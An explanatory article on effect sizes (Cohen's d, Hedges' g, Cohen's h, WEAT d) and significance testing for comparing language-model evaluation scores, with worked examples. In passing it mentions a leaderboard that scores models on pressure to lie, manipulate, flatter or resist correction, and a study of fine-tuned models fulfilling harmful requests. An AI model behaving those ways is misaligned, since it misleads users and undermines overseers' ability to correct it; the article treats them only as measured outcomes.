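# Cohen's d and Bayes factors for comparing the score distributions of machine-learning models

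## What is being compared when two models are scored on the same measure?

Cohen's d and the Bayes factor are statistics that compare two groups of measurements. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence that there is any difference. It is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. Both statistics came into machine learning from older experimental sciences, chiefly psychology. In machine learning, the two groups are usually the scores that two models earned on the same test.

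Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard*, for example, ranks language models by how well they behave in conversations that push them to lie, manipulate or resist correction. Another model scores each conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), the paper behind the leaderboard, reports results for 24 models on 904 such scenarios. Average scores range from 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 2.92 for Mistral Large 3, and 216 of the 276 pairs of models differ significantly.

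The runner-up, Claude 4.5 Opus, averages 4.65, a hundredth of a point below the top model. That difference is too small to make much of, while the 1.74 points between the top and bottom models are much harder to dismiss. Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and their averages alone aren't enough to judge the difference. Comparing two models means comparing their score distributions, where a model's score distribution is the set of separate scores, one per scenario, that its average summarizes.

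Two distributions are on the same measure only if the items, the scale and the scorer are all the same, and the scorer is easy to overlook. Petrova and Burden had judge models from three companies mark about 450 of the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge they used for the leaderboard, gave an average of 4.06, and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43. That difference of 0.63 is larger than the gap between rank 6 and rank 18 in the paper's ranking (4.00 to 3.45). The two judges mostly agreed about which responses were better, with a correlation of 0.77, so a ranking may well stay similar under a different judge. But comparing one judge's average for one model with the other judge's average for another would be close to meaningless.

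### Where the scores come from

The data from an evaluation form a table. Each row holds an item (a question, task or scenario), the name of a model, a score and, if the model attempted the item more than once, the attempt number. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for analysing such tables.

One model's scores differ from each other partly because some items are harder than others. They also differ because a language model usually generates its answers with some randomness, so it can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on item *i* as

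$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get if it answered that item endlessly often, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one particular answer. The variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$$

The first part reflects differences between items, and the second reflects differences between answers to the same item. Miller gives the example of a pass/fail test on which the model's chance of passing an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two parts are then 1/12 and 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging several answers per item reduces only the second part. Four answers per item halve the total variance, but more answers can never reduce it below a third of its original value.

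Models can have the same average score on two tasks even if the variation between questions and between attempts at the same question differs. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions than they did on the logic task.

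Training adds another source of spread, which testing one finished model can't reveal. Training a model twice on the same data with the same settings, but with a different random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance choices), produces two different models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, adapted a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. The margin of error ordinarily quoted for such a score, here ±3.4 points, reflects only the limited number of test items (1,000) and leaves out the variation between runs. Safety scores can also vary with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave a small Llama model the same additional training under five seeds. In their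 most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the resulting models fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

This is why a comparison has to name its unit of observation, that is, whether each data point is an item, a sampled answer or a training run. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle language-teaching tasks, has 1,000 tasks with three runs of each, which could be counted as 3,000 scores or 1,000. *L2-Bench* averages the runs of each task and treats the tasks as the data points, as Miller recommends. Pooling all 3,000 scores as if they were independent, an error that *GYROval* (2026) calls pseudoreplication, would make the result look more precise than it is.

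The right unit of analysis depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on the fixed items of a benchmark from its accuracy on all the items that could have been in it. For the fixed items, the only uncertainty comes from random variation in the model's answers. For the wider pool, the choice of items adds uncertainty, so the margins of error are wider, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed items but not on the wider pool. A claim that one training *method* beats another requires several training runs of each, and three runs per method give three data points for each method, however many items the test contains. Most comparisons of released models are between finished models, so the item is the natural unit.

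### A running example, and the terms it needs

In this example, two models, A and B, have scores between 0 and 1. The unit of observation is an item. Each model answers each of its items once, and the scores are independent. Model A averages 0.70 and model B averages 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.20. The number of scores per model, *n*, is 50, 500 or 5,000.

The **mean** is the ordinary average, the sum of the scores divided by their number. The **standard deviation** describes how far single scores typically lie from the mean:

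$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

If A's scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between 0.50 and 0.90. (A pass/fail test could not produce these figures. When every score is 0 or 1, a mean of 0.70 forces a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the scores in the example must allow partial credit.)

The **standard error** describes how far the *mean* would typically move if someone repeated the evaluation with fresh items. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of *n*. For 50 scores that is 0.20/√50, or 0.028. The gap between two means has a standard error of its own, and for unrelated groups it is

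$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

which here gives 0.04. It is easy to confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, and the confusion is costly. More data leave the standard deviation roughly where it was, because the items remain as varied as before, while the standard error keeps shrinking.

The **t statistic** is the gap divided by its standard error, here 0.10/0.04 = 2.5. The **p-value** is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the two models had the same true mean and every other assumption in the calculation also held. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value indicates a problem somewhere in the full set of assumptions, of which "no difference" is only one. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. For a t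 of 2.5 with 50 scores per model, p is about 0.014.

Explaining Bayes factors requires two more terms. The **likelihood** of a possible true gap is the probability of the observed data if the true gap had that value. If we treat the standard error of 0.04 as known, the observed gap of 0.10 is about 23 times as probable with a true gap of 0.10 as with a true gap of zero. However, nobody knew to try 0.10 before seeing the data. A **prior** is a probability distribution over the possible true gaps, fixed before looking at the data, and it determines how much weight each value gets in the calculation.

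With larger samples the example looks like this:

| Scores per model | Gap | Standard error of the gap | t | p | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 7.9 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.075 to 0.125 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 25 | below 10⁻¹³⁰ | 0.092 to 0.108 |

(A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions and if its assumptions hold, captures the true value 95% of the time.) Nothing about the models changes from row to row. Writing out t for two groups of equal size and equal spread shows where the growth comes from:

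$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

The fraction is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 in every row. Only the square root changes, so a hundred times as many scores makes t ten times as large.

The example treats A's scores and B's scores as unrelated, but in practice both models usually answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong. An analyst can then subtract the scores item by item and work with the differences, which removes the variation that the models share. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. The best answered 29.1% correctly and the worst 23.8%, with standard errors of 1.17 and 1.10 points. Under the formula for unrelated groups, this 5.3-point gap has a standard error of 1.6 points and a t of 3.3. Pairing does not change the gap, but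 it reduced the standard error of a typical gap in this data to about 1.3 points, which would put t near 4.

### How big, and how sure

We can ask how big the difference between two models' scores is, and how strong the evidence is that there is any difference. The raw gap gives the size of the difference in the units of the test, and Cohen's d gives it in standard deviations (the 0.5 in the formula above is Cohen's d for this simple case). The t statistic, the p-value and the Bayes factor all bear on the strength of the evidence, and all depend on how much data there is.

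A gap between two models that is statistically significant on a large benchmark can be too small to be significant on a small one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, before an unpaired test gives p below 0.05. When Chandrahas reanalysed published accuracies for nine models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 14,042 questions, a gap of 1.5 points between GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B was significant, even after a correction for making 36 comparisons. MMLU has about 86 times as many items as HumanEval, and the square root of 86 is a little over 9, so a drop from 11 points to somewhere above 1 is about what one should expect.

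Conversely, the same p-value can go with very different gaps. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* presents two simulated experiments that both have p = 0.001. The difference between the means is 2% of the baseline in one (confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%) and 35% in the other (confidence interval 23.7% to 46.3%).

People with statistical training often mistake statistical significance for practical importance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results, and found that this error was common. Prolific warns readers of its leaderboard against this mistake, and for that reason attaches a verbal effect-size label to each difference.

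The two questions aren't completely independent, though, because a small sample leaves the size of a difference uncertain even when there is decent evidence that one exists. With 50 scores per model, the difference in the example is comfortably significant, yet the interval for the gap runs from 0.02 to 0.18, or about 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations. With 5,000 scores per model, it runs from about 0.46 to 0.54 standard deviations. More data make the estimate of d more precise but don't tend to increase it, whereas t tends to keep growing with the sample size if the difference is real.

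## How is Cohen's d computed, and which standard deviation goes underneath?

Every version of Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation. The versions differ only in which standard deviation they use, and researchers don't always make clear which one they chose. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, complains that statisticians use the name "Cohen's d" for quantities that they calculate in different ways.

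### The pooled standard deviation

The usual version divides by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' standard deviations, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their numbers of scores. The formula weights each variance by its degrees of freedom, the number of scores minus one. In the running example, both standard deviations are 0.20, so the pooled value is also 0.20 and d is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, as before.

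The t statistic for unrelated groups contains the same ratio, so a reader can recover d from a published t and the sample sizes:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}}$$

With 50 scores per model, an unpaired t of 2.5 gives a d of 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions, and the unpaired t of 3.3 between the best and worst corresponds to a d of only about 0.12.

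Some authors leave out the "−2" in the pooled formula. With 50 scores per model, this only raises d from 0.50 to 0.505, but with three training runs per method it makes d 22% larger.

### When the two models have different spreads

Pooling makes most sense when the two models' scores are about equally spread out. Otherwise, d depends on how many scores each model has, even when the models themselves stay the same. Suppose A's standard deviation were 0.10 and B's 0.30, with the means still at 0.70 and 0.60. With 50 scores each, the pooled standard deviation is 0.224 and d is 0.45. With 500 scores for A and 50 for B, the pooled standard deviation is closer to A's and d is 0.76. With 50 scores for A and 500 for B, d is 0.35.

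One way to avoid this is to take the unweighted average of the two variances, and then the square root. That gives 0.45 in all three cases. It agrees with the pooled version whenever both models have the same number of scores, which they do if both answered every item. (Averaging the two standard deviations instead of the variances gives 0.50, so even "the average" is ambiguous.)

Another option is Glass's delta, which divides by the standard deviation of only one group, normally the control. Lakens recommends it when the two standard deviations differ substantially. It suits a comparison between a model and a fine-tuned copy because the original is a natural control. Delta then measures how far fine-tuning moved the mean, in standard deviations of the original's scores. Two rival models have no natural control, so we have to choose which standard deviation to use. With the unequal spreads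 above, delta is 1.0 if we divide by A's and 0.33 if we divide by B's. *Standardized Differences*, the guide to the R package effectsize, says the package's delta function uses the second group's standard deviation. Swapping the order of the models therefore changes delta's size as well as its sign.

### Hedges' g and small samples

In small samples d tends to come out too large. The sample standard deviation is sometimes too small by luck and sometimes too large, and dividing by a number that is too small raises d by more than dividing by one that is equally far too large lowers it. Hedges' g multiplies d by a correction factor:

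$$g = d\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_A+n_B)-9}\right)$$

With 50 scores per model, the correction factor is 0.992, so a d of 0.5 becomes a g of 0.496. The correction is negligible for item-level comparisons on ordinary benchmarks, but it matters when each observation is a training run. With three runs per method, the factor is 0.8, so a d of 1.0 becomes a g of 0.8. Lakens advises reporting g routinely because it is as easy to compute as d.

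The correction removes the average bias but not the noise. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, and so is any g that depends on it.

### When both models answer the same items

The paired d is the mean of the item-by-item differences divided by the standard deviation of those differences. (Psychologists write it $d_z$.) That standard deviation depends on how strongly the two models' item scores correlate. With ρ for the correlation,

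$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

In the running example, a correlation of 0.8 makes the standard deviation of the differences 0.20 × √0.4, or 0.126. The mean difference is still 0.10, so the paired d is 0.79. The table shows other correlations, with the t statistic from a paired test on 50 items. The ordinary d is 0.5 in every row.

| Correlation between the models' item scores | Standard deviation of the differences | Paired d | Paired t, 50 items |
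|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.283 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 0.79 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.063 | 1.58 | 11.2 |

The paired d is the smaller of the two when the models' scores are unrelated, because the difference between the scores then varies more than either score does.

The paired d measures how consistent the difference is from item to item. According to effectsize, a small but stable difference will have a large paired d. Two models from the same family tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so they can have a much larger paired d than two unrelated models with the same gap in mean score.

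Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. Lakens describes some who want an effect size to be the same whatever the design of the study, so they regard paired versions as overestimates. Others hold that the differences between items (or, in psychology, between people) are irrelevant to the hypothesis, so the effect size can leave them out. The design can change an effect size considerably. In an example with means of 7.7 and 8.7, partial eta squared, a related measure that expresses an effect as a share of variance, is 0.26 if the two sets of scores come from different people and 0.71 if they come from the same people.

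For comparing results across papers, the ordinary d seems better than the paired d. A paired d depends on both the gap between two models and the correlation between their scores, and a reader can't separate the two without knowing the correlation. If the correlation ρ is known and the two spreads are equal, multiplying the paired d by √(2(1−ρ)) gives the ordinary d. With ρ = 0.8, for example, a paired d of 0.79 becomes 0.79 × 0.632 = 0.5. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a psychology paper about word–colour associations, reports both a paired d and a d based on the average standard deviation where it can, because they use different denominators.

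The formulas for recovering d from t also differ. For paired data, dividing t by the square root of the number of items gives the paired d. Putting a paired t into the formula for unrelated groups gives neither the paired d nor the ordinary d. In the row with a correlation of 0.8, it gives 5.6 × 0.2 = 1.12, more than twice the ordinary d.

### The standard error and confidence interval of d

For two independent groups, the standard error of d is approximately

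$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{n_A+n_B}{n_A n_B}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_A+n_B)}}$$

The first term reflects uncertainty about the gap, and the second reflects uncertainty about the standard deviation in the denominator. With 50 scores per model and a d of 0.5, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.00125, so the standard error is 0.203. The 95% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.203, or 0.10 to 0.90. Exact intervals use the noncentral t distribution, which describes t when there is a true difference, but the result is nearly the same here. The second term grows with the square of d, so for a d of 5 from 50 scores per model, it would be about three times the first.

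*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) uses this formula to study whether language models can control their own internal activity. A model repeated a fixed sentence over 50 turns. After each turn it received a score calculated from its internal activations, and its task was to maximize that score. The researchers ran about 250 sentences from each of three datasets under two opposite scoring rules and compared the activations at the end. They also asked the models to classify the sentences. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but all the effect sizes were below 0.5.

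The data were paired because each sentence appeared under both scoring rules. Aoki and colleagues used a paired t-test to detect differences in the activations and an ordinary pooled d to measure their size. This combination is reasonable because pairing makes a small shift easier to detect, while the ordinary d compares the shift with the variation between sentences. The standard error formula is less suitable because it treats the two sets of measurements as independent. Measurements of the same sentences are probably positively correlated, which would make the published intervals too wide.

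The difference can be considerable. For equally spread, normally distributed scores from *n* shared items, an approximate standard error for the ordinary d is

$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}+\frac{d^2(1+\rho^2)}{4n}}$$

With 50 items and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.10, half the earlier value, and the interval for the running example narrows to about 0.30–0.70.

### Overlap, and the chance that one score beats another

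A d of 0.5 is easier to picture as a probability. Take one score at random from A and one from B. The difference between them has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.20²), or 0.283. If both distributions are bell curves, the probability that A's score is higher is

$$P(A>B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.10}{0.283}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This is the probability of superiority, also known as the common language effect size. Model B, the weaker of the two, still wins 36% of these random contests. (Lakens halves the sum of the variances before taking the square root, which would give 69%. That is the share of A's scores that lie above B's *mean*, a different quantity.)

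The overlap is the area that the two bell curves share, and it equals 2Φ(−d/2).

| d | Overlap | Probability that a random score from A beats one from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| 1 | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 32% | 92% |

There is more than one measure of overlap. Cohen's U₁ is the share of the two distributions' combined area that does not overlap. At a d of 0.5 it is 33%, not the 20% a reader might infer from the table.

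The 64% also applies only to scores drawn separately, typically from different items. If both models answer the *same* randomly chosen item, the probability that A scores higher is Φ of the paired d. With a correlation of 0.8 between the models' scores, A scores higher on about 79% of items.

All these conversions assume that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally spread. When they aren't, the values will be "biased in unknown ways", according to effectsize. The package also offers versions that don't make this assumption. For the probability of superiority, that version compares every score from A with every score from B and counts how often A's is higher.

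The assumption looks doubtful for the data in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for testing translation, and the paper measured each text's variety of vocabulary as the proportion of its words that were distinct. The pooled d between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 when they wrote in English, and from 0.66 to 1.49 in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Under the assumption, the largest figure, between Gemini and Claude, means that the distributions overlap by 46% and that a random text from Claude has an 85% chance of being the more varied one. But 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and none of Claude's did. Texts like that would give Gemini's distribution a long lower tail that a bell curve doesn't have. The d still shows that the averages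 are far apart relative to the spread, but I would not trust the two percentages without a direct count.

### Cohen's h for pass/fail scores

Pass/fail scores are very far from a bell curve, so the formula above can be wrong for them. Suppose A passes 70% of the items and B passes 60%. The standard deviation of a pass/fail score is √(p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate, so the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.49, and d is 0.21. A random score from A beats one from B only if A passes and B fails, which happens 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time, whereas the formula gives 56%. B wins 18% of the time, and the other 54% are ties.

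Cohen's h is an effect size designed for proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B}$$

For pass rates of 70% and 60%, h and d are both 0.21 to two decimals, because for a small gap h is approximately the gap divided by √(p(1−p)), which is d. The two diverge when the gap is large or a pass rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The arcsine puts pass rates on a scale where random error is about equally large at every rate. An observed pass rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 100%, so the same gap in percentage points is easier to detect near 0% or 100%. The standard error of h for independent groups is √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), whatever the pass rates are. With 50 items per model, it is 0.2, so an h of 0.21 would be barely larger than its standard error.

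*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how Cohen's h treats differences near the top of the scale. A fall in accuracy from 100% to 80% has an h of 0.93, while a fall from 80% to 60% has an h of only 0.44. Starting from 80%, accuracy would have to drop to about 36% to match the first fall. The first fall is about twice as large in terms of detectability, but both mean 20 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so whether to treat it as twice as large depends on the purpose.

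Ackerman and colleagues used Cohen's h to measure how much a model's accuracy changes when someone rewords a question or adds typing errors. For each question, they compared one original result, either 0 or 1, with the average over a few variants. Cohen's d works poorly on such data because scores that are all the same have a standard deviation of zero. Cohen's h needs no standard deviation and always lies between −π and π, but positive and negative values can cancel out in an average. For Llama 3 70B on a set of factual questions, the average h, divided by π, was −0.04, but the average of its absolute values was 0.15, because the variants raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others.

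### A d that cannot exceed 2

Papers also call the effect size in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) d, but it uses a different standard deviation. Caliskan and colleagues introduced the test in 2017 to look for stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. The test starts with two groups of target words, such as stereotypically male occupations (engineer, doctor) and stereotypically female ones (nurse, secretary). Each target word's score is its average similarity to a set of male words (he, man) minus its average similarity to a set of female words (she, woman). The effect size is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all target words in both groups.

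*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies the test in several languages, calls this "Cohen's effect size d". But the pooled standard deviation measures only the variation within each group, while WEAT's version also includes the distance between the groups. Suppose that the groups contain equally many words, that their means are D apart, and that the average variance within them is σ². Each group's mean is then D/2 away from the overall mean. The variance of all the words together is therefore σ² + D²/4, and

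$$d_{\text{WEAT}} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+D^2/4}}$$

If there is no variation within the groups, the denominator is D/2 and the result is exactly 2. Any variation within the groups increases the denominator and reduces the result, so $d_{\text{WEAT}}$ can never exceed 2, however far apart the groups are. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, prove the same bound with a slightly different argument. They consider the bound an advantage for comparing embedding models, because the score has the same possible extremes for every model.

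For comparisons with an ordinary d, however, it is a trap. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ gives a conversion between the two:

$$d_{\text{WEAT}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1+d^2/4}}$$

Small values hardly change, and the running example's 0.5 would become 0.49. But an ordinary d of 2 becomes 1.41, 5 becomes 1.86 and 10 becomes 1.96. WEAT results of 1.86 and 1.96 therefore look almost identical, even though the second separation is twice the first in units of within-group spread. Labels such as "large", which Cohen attached to the ordinary d, also mean something different on a scale that stops at 2.

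There is a simpler way to see where the bound comes from. With equal groups, $d_{\text{WEAT}}$ is twice the correlation between a word's score and its group membership (coded as 0 or 1), and a correlation can't exceed 1. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *Generalized Cohen’s d for Multiple Means and Polytomous Settings*, gives a formula for converting such correlations to d that also covers unequal groups:

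$$d = \frac{r_{pb}}{\sqrt{1-r_{pb}^2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}$$

Here $r_{pb}$ is the correlation, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the words in each group. WEAT's version lacks the first square root, so its maximum is 1/√(p₁p₂), which is 2 for equal groups but 3.3 if one group contains a tenth of the words. *Global Voices, Local Biases* adapts the test to allow groups of different sizes, so its results no longer share a maximum of 2.

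The ceiling also depends on whether the standard deviation divides by *N*, the number of words, or by *N* − 1. The derivation above divides by *N*. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *N* − 1 and lowers the ceiling for equal groups to 2√((N−1)/N). This ceiling is 1.94 for 16 target words and 1.732 for four. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) report a value of 1.7299 for four occupations, with footballer and bishop against hairdresser and sociologist. That is so close to 1.732 that they probably used the sample standard deviation. If they did, the result is almost the highest possible, and the ordinary pooled d for the same four words would be about 28.

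## Where do "small", "medium" and "large" come from, and do they fit models?

Jacob Cohen, the American psychologist after whom d is named, labelled values of d "small", "medium" and "large" to help researchers decide how much data to collect. That decision depends on a test's **power**, the probability that the test gives a significant result if there is a difference of a given size. In an early survey, Cohen calculated the power of 2,088 tests from one volume of a psychology journal for small, medium and large effects, according to Replication Index's *READER’S DIGEST*. The average power for a medium effect was 48%, which Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, compares to the chance of getting heads in a coin toss.

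### Three values for planning a study

A power calculation requires an assumed effect size, and for a new measure there may be nothing to base it on. For such cases, Cohen's handbook, *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1969, second edition 1988), offered three values of d: 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05, an unpaired comparison needs 26 observations per group to have 80% power to detect a large effect, 64 for a medium one and 393 for a small one.

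Cohen admits to having set the values subjectively. A medium effect was supposed to be one that a careful observer would probably notice with the naked eye. A small effect had to be noticeably smaller than that without being trivial, and a large one had to be as far above medium as small was below it. The handbook's examples are mostly about height and IQ:

| d | Label | Cohen's examples |
|---|---|---|
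| 0.2 | Small | Average height of 15- and 16-year-old girls (half an inch apart) |
| 0.5 | Medium | Average height of 14- and 18-year-old girls (an inch apart); average IQ of clerical and semiskilled workers (about 8 points apart) |
| 0.8 | Large | Average height of 13- and 18-year-old girls; average IQ of people with a PhD and typical first-year college students |

In the handbook, Cohen calls the definitions arbitrary and warns that people could misunderstand them. "Small", "medium" and "large" are relative to the field, and even to the topic and method of a study, so Cohen recommends the three values only when there is no better basis for an estimate. Cohen defends them by arguing that all conventions are arbitrary, including the 0.05 threshold, and that researchers would gain more than they lost from a common frame of reference.

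This defence seems reasonable for planning a study. Researchers who don't assume an effect size tend to pick a customary sample size, and may not realize how often a test of that size will miss a real effect. Cohen (1990) points out that with 30 observations per group, a test has only a 47% chance of detecting a medium effect. The defence is weaker when researchers use the words to describe a finished result, because by then they have an estimate and usually know something about what the scores mean.

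Cohen's labels are inconsistent across statistics. For correlations, Cohen defines small, medium and large as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A medium d of 0.5 between two equally large groups corresponds to a correlation of only 0.243 between group membership and score, which is below the medium threshold. A large correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a d of about 1.15. The same data can therefore show a medium effect when the researcher reports d and a smaller one when the researcher reports the correlation.

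### More labels, and other cut-offs

Sawilowsky (2009), in *New Effect Size Rules of Thumb*, added "very small" (0.01), "very large" (1.2) and "huge" (2.0). The article is about simulations that check how well statistical tests work, and Sawilowsky wanted such simulations to include effects outside 0.2 to 0.8. The 1.2 came from a 1984 collection of findings about student learning, in which positive reinforcement had roughly that effect. The 2.0 came from reports on mentoring.

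Education researchers disagree about whether to believe effects of this size. Sawilowsky cites John Hattie's collection of 800 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of other studies), about 75 of which found effects above 1. HuffPost's *What Is a Large Effect Size?* objects that Hattie included studies with no control group, and others whose control group never saw the material on the test. If, as it claims, even an effect of 0.40 is very unusual in studies without these problems, education researchers should be impressed by some effects smaller than Cohen's medium.

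Typical effect sizes differ between fields, so some psychologists have proposed cut-offs for their own fields. Quantargo's *interpret d*, a guide to an R function that converts values of d into words, includes one set for social psychology (Lovakov and Agadullina, 2021) and one for research on individual differences (Gignac and Szodorai, 2016). The function uses Cohen's values by default, according to its source code, *interpret cohens d*. The first row below shows how it applies them.

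| Rule | Very small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, as the R function applies it | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Lovakov and Agadullina | below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.65 | 0.65 or more |
| Gignac and Szodorai | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.63 | 0.63 or more |

A d of 0.7 is medium in the first row and large in the other two. Part of the disagreement comes from turning Cohen's single values into ranges. The R function treats 0.5 as the point where "medium" starts. If we instead label each d by the nearest of Cohen's three values, "medium" runs from 0.35 to 0.65, which almost exactly matches the range for social psychology.

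"Very small" is the least settled label. Sawilowsky uses it for 0.01, while in the table it means anything below 0.2 or 0.15. The statistics wiki of MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, mentions a suggestion to use it for values below 0.1. The wiki also repeats advice to use effect sizes from the relevant context wherever possible, rather than "canned" ones like Cohen's. Cohen might well have agreed. Sawilowsky recalls proposing an encyclopedia of effect sizes for researchers to consult when planning a study, and says Cohen was keen on the idea.

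### What the labels do to model comparisons

Cohen's words have spread to evaluations of language models. Prolific labels the differences on its leaderboard "negligible", "small", "moderate" or "large". In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) gives students of computing and electrical engineering Cohen's three values, but only as rough guides. Krishnamachari advises reporting the difference in natural units first, such as milliseconds or percentage points, with d as a supplement.

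On pass/fail benchmarks, the labels make most differences sound unimportant. Cohen used the same three values for Cohen's h, the effect size for proportions. His examples of proportions that differ by an h of about 0.2 include 5% and 10%, 40% and 50%, and 90% and 95%. A model that improves from 90% to 95% makes half as many errors, but its improvement counts as "small". Starting from 50%, a model would have to reach 74% for a medium improvement and 86% for a large one. The difference between the best and worst of the six models that Mandujano Reyes compared has a d of about 0.12, which is below Cohen's value for "small".

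For other measures, nearly every d is large. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that language models get wrong despite giving the right answer a substantial probability. Many answers can begin in several ways ("Saint Petersburg" or "St Petersburg"), so the paper uses the probability of the model's most probable way of beginning the right answer. In one model, this averaged 0.26 across 128 failures and 0.78 across 840 comparable successes, for a d of 2.98. The same comparison in 18 models gave absolute values of d from 1.01 to 4.30.

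All 18 differences are large by Cohen's standard. Sawilowsky's extra labels help a little, but 2.98 and 4.30 are both "huge", although the second is 44% larger. The two averages, 0.26 and 0.78, are more informative than any of these words. (These comparisons are between answers from the same model, but the labels would work the same way for two models.)

A label also doesn't account for how often an effect repeats. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Model A gets each step right 99% of the time and model B 98% of the time, so h for a single step is 0.08, far below "small". But if errors on different steps are independent, A completes 60.5% of tasks and B only 36.4%, and h is 0.49, or about "medium". The only change is that the unit of observation is now a task instead of a step.

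### Can 32 scenarios detect a medium difference?

Prolific also uses Cohen's medium effect for its original purpose. The leaderboard covers 37 behaviours, such as flattery and resistance to correction, and Prolific aims for 32 scenarios per behaviour in order to have 80% power for a d of 0.5. Its tests are paired, because the models face the same scenarios. The number 32 probably comes from a standard approximation:

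$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 31.4$$

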